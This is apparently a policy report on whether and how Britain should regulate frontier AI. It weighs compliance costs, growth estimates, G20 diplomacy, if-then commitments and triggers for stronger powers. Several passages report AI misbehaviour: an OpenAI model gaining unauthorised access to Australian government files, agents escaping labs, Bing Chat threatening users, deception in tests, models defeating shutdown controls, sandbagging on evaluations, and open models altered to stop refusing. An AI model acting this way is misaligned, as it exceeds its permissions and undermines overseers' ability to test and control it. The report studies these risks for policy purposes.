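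Neither estimate is much use for frontier models, because both concerned products such as recruitment software and were made before European legislators added the duties for general-purpose models.

The full duties in California, New York and Illinois apply to so few companies that a rough calculation may be good enough. A developer that needed 20 extra staff at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The staffing figure is a guess, and companies that know the real one have a reason to exaggerate it when they lobby. If ten developers each spent that much to comply with a similar British law, the total would be about £75 million a year, or less if Britain accepted the documents they already write for California and the EU.

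### The £400 billion

The business committee's figure of an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years rests on work by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the average gain when a worker uses AI for a suitable task (estimated at 30%) by the share of tasks AI can help with and the share of firms likely to use it in their core business. For Britain and the United States, it estimates an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

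The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used the top of that range, which gives up to £38 billion of extra output each year and, with compounding, the £400 billion. The bottom gives about £120 billion. Filippucci and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of about 0.1 points, which would make Britain about £30 billion richer. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the range at 0.4 to 0.9 points. The top estimate then rose by nearly half when the assumptions changed. Britain had no comparable survey of how many firms use AI, so the economists inferred the number from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.

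A control on frontier developers would put only part of this money at risk. Filippucci and colleagues assumed AI with the abilities of 2023's language models, plus additional software built on them in the faster scenarios. A British accountancy firm could therefore gain its share of the £400 billion using models already on sale. Most of the uncertainty is about whether firms will adopt AI. The economists expect 30% of British firms to be using it in their core business by 2034 if it spreads like electricity, and about 60% if it spreads like mobile phones.

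The same assumption means the estimate leaves out whatever newer models could add, which might be a lot if they speed up medical research. Filippucci and colleagues also list access to the most advanced models as a condition for the gains.

The OECD's assumptions imply a rough ceiling on the cost of delay. If every AI product always reached Britain three months late, the economy would stay three months behind where it could have been. That would cost about £9.5 billion a year at the highest growth rate and £3 billion at the lowest. If only a tenth of the gains depended on the newest models, the cost would be between £300 million and £950 million a year.

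By the break-even method, a £9.5 billion measure would have to cut the yearly chance of losing 690,000 people by about 0.7 percentage points to justify its cost, and a £300 million measure by 0.02 points. Suspending one model for 30 days would usually cost much less than either, because most customers could switch to a rival.

### Products that arrive late, or not at all

Italy has tried something close to a suspension. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians began using tools that get round internet blocks.

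The ban therefore did little lasting damage to programmers' output, but it also failed to keep determined people away from ChatGPT. It gave the authority some leverage, since OpenAI added privacy information and an age check before it restored the service. A suspension in 2026 would probably do more damage. Hardly any company had built its systems around ChatGPT by March 2023, whereas a hospital that now runs its appointments through a model can't replace it in two days.

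The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more worrying precedent. Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But the GDPR applied to anyone with an app that handled personal data, including students working alone. A law with a $500 million revenue threshold would exempt nearly all of them. Large companies are more likely to launch late than to withdraw permanently. Meta released its social network Threads in Britain and the United States in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December, citing the difficulty of complying with new rules there.

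Avoiding regulation doesn't guarantee access either. Britain had no frontier AI law when it was twice left without access to Anthropic models in 2026. The US government first blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Then in September, Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to a letter from AISI's director to MPs quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

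Whether companies would leave Britain depends on which models the law covers. If the duties applied to models developed in Britain, Google could escape them by moving researchers from its DeepMind headquarters in London to California. If they applied to models sold in Britain, moving would not help, because a Californian company would have the same duties. Britain also has few large training runs to lose. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*.

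The same think tank thinks the United States has already used its lead in technology to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A minister would have to consider the risk of a US tariff on British cars, which no compliance estimate includes, as well as the price of an audit.

### Who can afford the rules

Nobody has yet measured whether frontier AI laws help the biggest developers, which can most easily afford to comply, so the GDPR is again the best available guide. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

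The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. For AI, the risk is probably greatest for a company just reaching the threshold. The assumed $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The smaller company might sell itself to a larger rival rather than pay that much. Increasing duties gradually between, say, $500 million and $5 billion of revenue would reduce that pressure.

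### The state's own bill

AISI costs about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, or roughly £1 for each person in Britain. A separate regulator of the same size would double that, and it may cost more, since AISI doesn't employ inspectors or defend its decisions in court. Computing is a smaller expense, at least for tests like Zero Energy, where 12 runs of the most capable model cost about $2,000.

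Funding regulators in later years may be harder than setting them up. At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. One of them, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said was equivalent to a 35% cut. She told MPs and peers that a lack of resources held her staff back more than a lack of legal powers. If Parliament created a frontier AI regulator in a panic and then froze its budget, companies would still have to file paperwork, but the regulator would have fewer and fewer staff to review it.

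### What it costs to do nothing

Leaving the rules as they are also has costs. The breach at Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, more than ten times the combined yearly cost assumed here for a new regulator and for compliance by ten developers. The comparison is fair only if the rules would prevent such attacks, and a reporting duty on AI developers might not have prevented this one.

The business committee's argument about trust goes further, because it implies that safeguards would increase growth. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee thinks small firms in particular would gain the confidence to use AI. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan likewise told the human rights committee that the country would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI "with trust". Safeguards could plausibly have this effect. A dentist can't test whether a model leaks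 patients' records, but might buy one that an independent expert had checked.

If safeguards moved Britain a tenth of the way from the OECD's slowest scenario to its fastest, the economy would be about £27 billion larger after ten years. Adoption accounts for only part of the difference between the scenarios, because the fastest also assumes more capable software.

The evidence that safeguards would have this effect is thin. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, yet 66% already used it regularly, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. A survey also can't show whether a law about frontier laboratories would change what other businesses, such as dental practices, buy. The committee also hopes that Britain could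 export its skill in testing AI, but it gives no figure for this.

Ministers should therefore treat faster adoption as a possible bonus. The case for a safeguard rests on weaker evidence if the safeguard is worth its cost only when it speeds up growth.

### What Britain can bargain with

Parliament can set conditions for anyone who sells a model to British customers, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer will normally accept the conditions if they cost less than it earns in Britain. If it made £500 million a year from British customers, it would be very unlikely to leave because of a £10 million reporting duty. But it probably would leave if Britain tried to make it postpone a worldwide launch or abandon its next training run, since its whole business depends on those. Britain produces only about 3% of the world's output. The EU can demand more because it produces about five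 times as much.

British courts can act against AI developers that have offices in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff there, so a regulator could interview employees and collect fines, but it couldn't inspect a data centre in Texas. Disconnecting a British data centre would affect the copies of a model that run there, though the company might serve its British customers from Ireland instead. The government can use contracts to influence the products its departments buy, but few developers would change their training methods to win a contract.

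Expertise in testing is a more unusual source of influence. AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, so it can give American developers help that their own government may be unable to provide. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If AISI helped a country find a serious flaw, that country could make the developer fix it for everybody.

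In September, Washington showed how easily it could take that influence away. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. ITPro reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior US official told Politico this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites newspaper reports that the White House had reversed the decision by 11 October. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, which a British law requiring access might have made harder. But under such a law, a company would have to choose openly between two governments, whereas in September it needed only to stop cooperating with AISI.

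### Harms that cross the border

How much a British law can do depends mainly on where the harm begins.

| How the harm begins | What a British law could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A British company's AI agents go wrong | Require monitoring, reporting and a way to shut them down | Faults that nobody notices |
| Someone in Britain misuses a closed model | Make the developer block or report dangerous requests | People who get round the safeguards |
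| A criminal abroad misuses a closed model | Very little, unless the developer changes the model worldwide | Most of these attacks |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Restrict British developers and download sites | Foreign releases and existing copies |
| Agents escape from a foreign laboratory | Help British organisations find out and respond sooner | The escape itself |

Australia has already experienced this last kind of harm. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, Business Standard reported. Breaking into a government computer was already illegal in Australia, but the law didn't help because the mistake happened in a company that Australian officials didn't supervise.

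One country's controls can achieve less as open-weight models improve. The business committee warns that systems developed abroad could become embedded throughout the British economy. Some British companies would then depend on models whose developers have no office in Britain and no contract with them. A British regulator could still tell a bank how to use such a model safely, but it couldn't make a developer in Hangzhou withdraw the model from an attacker in a third country.

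### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's answer is to persuade other countries to adopt similar safeguards. In December 2026, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, and he wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would be based on his four guardrails, which cover human control, openness by developers, independent checks and wide public benefit. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the leaders meet in Miami this December.

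Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles that each country then applied for itself. He described the method to the United Nations in September, as ABC Color reported in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is encouraging as a procedure, but the politics are less favourable now. The 2008 crisis was hurting every large economy, including the American one, whereas the American government in 2026 thinks it is winning a race and sees less reason to share control.

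British officials seem to have a two-stage plan, according to Politico reporting relayed by enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. They would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

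The plan is at an early stage. Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a lot more work. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects only something very general in Miami. He said officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at meetings the winter before and in March, so Britain has about four months to decide what it wants. The business committee asked ministers to publish their objectives within three months of its November report.

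Burnham told MPs that the world couldn't wait until November 2027. By then, at AISI's estimated pace, leading models could complete cyber tasks almost six times as long as those they can complete now. A compact that only repeated the four guardrails would then be a poor result for a year of diplomacy. An agreement to report escapes and thefts of model weights to one another within 72 hours would be more useful, though less impressive to announce.

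### Washington and Beijing

In September the G20's technology ministers unanimously backed a quite different approach, the Carolina Principles, which the Trump administration had proposed. These call for separate rules in each industry and discourage countries from creating new bodies to regulate AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in December. They aren't binding, so Parliament could still create the regulator that the business committee wants. But Burnham would have to explain why Britain was promoting a different approach by November, after endorsing the principles in September.

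Trump's objection goes beyond the details. He posted in September that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. His officials prefer to sell American AI to allies through an export programme, which the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes, and to make agreements with one country at a time. The other G20 members adopted a declaration that covered AI at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States didn't attend, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Britain could therefore get a Manchester declaration without Trump, but it would do little about frontier training, because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

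China's position is less clear. It supported the Carolina Principles, but in the same week a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety to keep control of the technology. The account also complained that Anthropic wouldn't give China its most powerful models. Chinese officials might therefore accept a duty to report accidents but reject limits on training, because such limits could preserve an American lead.

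The United States and China are also talking without Britain. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel could be more useful in an emergency than anything the G20 signs, because it would carry warnings between the two countries with the most capable laboratories. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, and other countries have no right to the information exchanged through it.

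Britain could instead work with countries in a similar position. In September, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led it, and Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, but Britain did not, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In a Politico report relayed by the Armenian site Mitk.am, a person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. The caution is understandable, since AISI had just lost its early access to American models, but it limits Britain's leverage. Britain alone can threaten to shut a developer out of 3% of the world economy, while Britain, the EU, Canada and Australia together could threaten to shut it out of more than a fifth.

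Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* compare Burnham's role to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. That role requires both sides to want an agreement. One Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

### Setting an example or moving the problem

People who want Britain to act first argue that somebody has to. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law within a year, and several countries followed Britain in setting up institutes like AISI. Having rules in force would also give British negotiators a specific proposal and evidence of its cost. The business committee wants ministers to introduce safeguards at home without waiting for an international agreement.

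Opponents answer that a national restriction only moves the activity abroad. Italians got round the ChatGPT ban within days, and a developer that couldn't train a model in Britain could rent computers in another country. If the training moved to a country with weaker oversight, the world might even become slightly less safe. The two sides are partly talking about different measures. The laws and institutes that other governments copied cost little and let developers carry on. There is much less reason to expect those governments to copy a ban that had driven AI companies out of Britain.

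A worked example makes the disagreement clearer. Assume there really is a 0.7% yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills 690,000 people in Britain, an expected loss of about £9.7 billion a year. Assume also that a fifth of this risk comes from models and uses that a British law can reach, that the law prevents half of it, and that a fifth of the benefit is lost when people switch to foreign or open models. The share of the risk that the law removes is then

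0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%

which is worth about £770 million a year. A £150 million package of reporting, testing and inspection would easily be worth its cost, but a £1 billion restriction wouldn't, even though the danger in this example is real and very large. For a British ban on frontier training, the law's reach might be 2% of the risk rather than 20%, because so little of that training happens in Britain. The benefit would fall to about £77 million.

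An international agreement that covered 80% of the risk, and otherwise worked equally well, would be worth £3.1 billion a year to Britain alone. If Britain set an example by passing the £1 billion restriction first, and this made such an agreement ten percentage points more likely, the restriction's expected benefit would rise by about £230 million a year, bringing the total just high enough to cover its cost. If it raised the chance by only one point, or annoyed the US government enough to lower it, Britain would do better to start with the cheaper package.

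## When should a government move to stronger measures, or withdraw them?

A government can decide in advance which findings would make it tighten its rules and which would make it relax them. This works only if somebody can make the necessary measurements in time and has the authority to act on the results. If AI progresses at the pace AISI estimates, a government that needs two years to pass a law would have to start when models could complete tasks only about 3% as long as the ones it feared. Parliament could remove most of that delay by passing the law early, with powers that come into force only after a specified finding.

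### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model gains a particular ability, its developer will have particular protections in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023. Its main example is a tripwire that a model would cross by giving a malicious novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky imagined a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare.

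The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined person from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

People can accept this promise even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing.

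It is much harder to know when a model has crossed the line. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so Karnofsky suggested laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, and Hong and colleagues later ran roughly that kind of trial. So few of their novices finished that the true success rate with AI could have been as high as about 13%. Even with these results, a minister could not have known which side of a 10% line the models were on, and the tasks were only part of what a weapon would require. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, so that protections begin when cheaper tests suggest a model is near the line, much as several companies' extra safeguards did in 2025.

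Other promises have been less reliable. Karnofsky thought governments might be able to base regulation on tested if-then commitments in about two years. Two years later, none of the three American state laws sets a tripwire itself. Anthropic's decision not to pause if it lacks a significant lead resembles an "escape clause" Karnofsky had suggested, which would free a company from its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. He hoped companies wouldn't need it soon.

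The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise people might have made in 2020 to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. It argues that companies should now stop as if they had made that promise, because models have since done these things or come close. But the imagined condition may have been too crude, since a model that deceives people in a contrived test may be harmless in ordinary use. This disagreement can't be settled without a precise definition from 2020. A government should therefore specify the test, the score and the number of repetitions when it defines a trigger.

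### How much evidence to demand first

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to reveal. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened, so other developers couldn't learn from it.

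Casper and colleagues also pointed out that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

Their most pointed argument is about motives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years demanding more research in order to delay regulation, and five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had commercial ties that it did not list. These ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong, because the evidence is sometimes weak and an honest scientist can say so too.

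Many of the same authors moved closer to their critics the following year. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up research. Three of them, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, also led the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested after his veto. The report, published in June 2025, counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harms. It recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and California passed SB 53 a few months later.

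The two camps now mostly agree on rules that make companies reveal what they know, though they could still disagree about whether to stop a model. Casper and colleagues object most strongly to postponing disclosure rules for lack of evidence, and Bommasani's high standard applied to measures that commit a government much further.

A government can design a rule to obtain a fact it lacks. Suppose a developer reports three escapes by AI agents in a year. If it must also report how many agents it ran, and the number is 30,000, officials can calculate a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it reports three more escapes the next year but ran 3 million agents, the rate has fallen a hundredfold, and ministers have a reason to relax their measures.

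The evidence on biological misuse would cost more to collect. Researchers would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an AI model that doubled novices' success rate from 6% to 12%. That is more than four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. No single company has much reason to pay for a trial that large, but a law could make the largest developers share the cost. The law should also specify which decision the result will inform, because otherwise a trial can become an excuse for delaying it.

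### Who declares the trigger?

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to create a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The consequences are limited because the related review before release is voluntary. If a finding that a model had crossed the threshold could halt it, the developer would need a way to challenge a test it wasn't allowed to see. British courts partly address this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't.

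In Britain, AISI could run the test and a separate regulator could declare the result. A second team should repeat the test before the regulator acts, and the developer's engineers should be able to point out faults, such as the configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy tests. If the result still stood, the developer could appeal to a judge.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would give a similar job to the AI safety institutes of several countries, which would decide when AI was too close to escaping control. One reader complained that this left the crucial detail for someone else to work out later. Another, responding to a version called *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop. That criticism is fair for any trigger that doesn't leave a safety margin before the point of danger.

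An incident trigger depends on something that has already happened, such as an agent breaking into a company that was not part of its test. The NCSC could declare that the trigger has been met, using logs from the victim and the developer. The most likely ground for appeal is that officials have blamed the wrong model. Officials should warn other possible targets at once, but restrict a model only once evidence links it to the attack.

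Incident triggers also miss harm that builds up gradually. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using frontier models to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn to turn drones into weapons. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, these cases haven't reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. A law triggered only by 50 deaths in one incident would not cover any of them. A regulator could also count smaller incidents and investigate if the yearly total exceeded a set number.

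### Review dates, expiry dates and dormant powers

If a measure has a review date, it is reconsidered then without anyone having to make a declaration. The minister reports on what it has revealed, what it has cost and whether the original reasons for it still hold, and MPs decide whether to keep it. AISI should publish its own evidence before the debate so that MPs don't have to rely on the minister's account. A company that disagrees can lobby MPs, but a court could normally help only if the decision was legally flawed.

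The Coronavirus Act 2020 required a Commons vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. The motion covered all the powers together, so an MP who supported sick pay but disliked a police power couldn't vote to keep one and drop the other. An AI law could avoid this by requiring a separate vote on each power.

An expiry clause ends a measure unless Parliament acts to renew it, so the minister has to produce evidence for keeping it. But a developer that expects a rule to lapse in six months may wait rather than pay to comply. The clause works better if the law specifies what evidence would justify renewal, such as two failed retests, and lets the developer challenge a renewal made without it.

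A dormant power is one that Parliament has put into law but nobody can use until a condition is met. For AI, the condition could be a published finding from AISI, confirmed by a second team and followed by a ministerial order that both Houses approve within a week. A judge could cancel the order if the finding didn't satisfy the condition. Passing the law in advance would let MPs debate the difficult questions about compensation and free speech before an emergency.

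A government may never use the powers it holds in reserve. In 1928 Parliament passed an Act to fix the date of Easter, but the Act needed a later order to bring it into force, and no government has made one. A minister might have a stronger reason to hesitate over AI, such as fear of offending the US government. The law could require a minister who declined to act on a confirmed finding to tell Parliament why within days. The regulator would also need staff and a rehearsed procedure from the start.

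### Triggers that come too late

A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, a government should start preparing when models reach

feared level ÷ 2^(months needed to respond ÷ months per doubling)

Suppose ministers decide that a model able to complete 40-hour cyber tasks would be too dangerous without new controls, and that the length of task models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months. If the controls need a bill that takes two years to pass, ministers should start work on it when models can do 70-minute tasks. If they need only a new test that takes five months to build, ministers can wait until models reach about 19 hours. If a dormant power would take a month to bring into force, they can wait until about 34 hours.

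Claude Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's eight-hour tasks. On the same trend, models would progress from eight-hour to 40-hour tasks in about 11 months, less than half the time needed for the bill. If progress slows, Parliament would have spent time on a law it didn't yet need. AISI would also need longer tests to show when a model had reached 40 hours.

AI could make the problem worse if it begins to automate its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments respond faster by using AI safely in their own work, with safeguards against abuse. This could help officials read safety reports more quickly, but much of the time it takes to pass an Act is spent reaching agreement, which people would still have to do themselves.

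A threshold doesn't help if AISI can't test the model, as happened when Anthropic withheld its latest one in September. A law could treat an untested frontier model as if it had crossed the threshold, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate. But the law would also punish a company whose own government had forbidden it to share the model, so lawmakers would need to include an exception or the governments would need to reach a diplomatic agreement.

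Testers also need enough time with a model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that developers disclose who will test a model, with what resources, and for how many weeks. A regulator could then object to a three-day test before it started.

A developer that knows the test questions could also train its model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact, so that the model appears to be below the threshold. A model may also memorise the answers without the developer intending it, and look more dangerous than it is. Regulators can reduce both problems by keeping some tasks secret, replacing them regularly and letting skilled testers try to draw out the model's best performance. Secrecy makes appeals harder, so a regulator could publish old tasks once it had replaced them.

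### After a first disaster

Governments can also respond too strongly. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The powers were supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing them until 2000, when it passed a permanent Terrorism Act. The renewals weren't necessarily mistakes, since the violence in Northern Ireland lasted for most of that time.

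The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a much more harmful error. They made senior American officials preoccupied with chemical and biological terrorism, as Bergen (2026) describes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to an extract in Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Bergen still thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants couldn't, and he doesn't conclude that people should ignore warnings about AI.

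A disaster should change a minister's estimate of the risk, but by less than public fear might suggest. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI will cause a mass-casualty attack about once a century or about once a decade. Her estimate of the yearly chance is 5.5%. If an attack happens the following year, she should become about 91% confident in the higher rate, and her estimate should rise to 9.2%. A colleague who had been 95% sure of the lower rate should move from about 1.5% to 4.1%, a larger increase in proportion because the attack surprised him more. Both estimates are still below 10% a year, so neither should assume that another attack is about to follow.

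In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of an AI-enabled terrorist attack, an exercise that imagines a disaster has happened and works out why. They defined such an attack by the casualty and damage thresholds in some AI laws. Stephen Casper, who worked on the pre-mortem, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) that he hoped it would help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, lead to a better-informed discussion so that governments could prevent another. Carpenter (2025), also at Harvard, proposes a more formal way to use scenarios to think about AI catastrophes that nobody has observed, with the aim of discouraging both complacency and overreaction.

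The Belfer researchers expect the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The right response would depend on which was used. If the attacker bypassed a closed model's safeguards, a regulator could order the developer to block the dangerous function and could check whether similar models had the same weakness. If the attacker used an open-weight model, suspending closed models would not stop a second attack and might take a useful tool away from defenders.

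Even removing the open model from its official page would achieve little. Casper said that Hugging Face publicly hosted about 15,000 models that users had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, and that such changes cost a few thousand dollars at most. He expected an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026. AISI could test that forecast within weeks, and ministers could decide now what to do if it comes true.

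### A worked example

Suppose ministers accept everything in the AISI directors' letter and want to tie each of the five levels of response to a finding. The table illustrates one way to do this, and its thresholds and times are rough choices.

| Level | Finding that would justify it | Finding that would end or relax it | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | AI does a growing share of a developer's research | The share stays flat for two years and tests show no new dangerous abilities | Weeks to request data; about five months to build a new test network |
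| Preparedness | A model breaks into a test network defended as well as a typical hospital's | Hospitals recover from simulated AI attacks within a day, three years running | Days to issue advice; years to replace old systems |
| Disclosure duties | A developer conceals a serious incident or refuses to give officials important figures | For three years, no official uses the reports in a decision | One to two years |
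| Independent verification | AISI finds that a safety claim is false, or staff stop checking most AI-written code | Every developer passes three yearly audits in a row | One to two years, or longer if auditors are scarce |
| Approval and stop powers | Two teams find that a named model can defeat its shutdown controls, or can still help a novice make a weapon with its safeguards on | The repaired model passes a retest, or the order expires after 30 days | Two years to pass the law; days to use it |

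The letter reports that AI's share of research work is rising, which supplies the finding in the first row, but it doesn't name a model or describe a failed shutdown, as the last row requires. A minister who waited for the last finding before drafting a bill, however, would have no power to act on it for two years.

A government can relax a measure without abolishing it. A hospital that passed its exercises could spend less on emergency work but should keep its backups. Developers with good records might need an audit only every third year.

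A sceptic would probably keep the preparedness row unchanged, because ordinary criminals also attack hospitals. She might change the last row to require evidence from real conditions, where security staff are defending the network. She might also want disclosure duties to expire after three years unless ministers could name a decision that the reports had improved.

A supporter of early controls would apply the measure in the last row sooner. He might require a developer to get permission for further training once AI systems did most of its research without close supervision, even if no model had failed a shutdown test. He would argue that by the time a model failed one, its developer might no longer understand it well enough to repair it. He would lift the requirement only when the developer could show that people remained in control, which the sceptic would call impossible to prove.

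The supporter and the sceptic may be closer on thresholds than they think. If the supporter would act when models can complete eight-hour cyber tasks and the sceptic would wait for 40 hours, they would act only about 11 months apart on AISI's trend. They disagree more about what should happen when there is no new evidence, for example because AISI has lost access to a model. The sceptic would let the restriction lapse, and the supporter would keep it until somebody had tested the model. They might compromise by letting restrictions lapse for a model on its developer's own servers but keeping them for a model whose weights the developer wants to publish.
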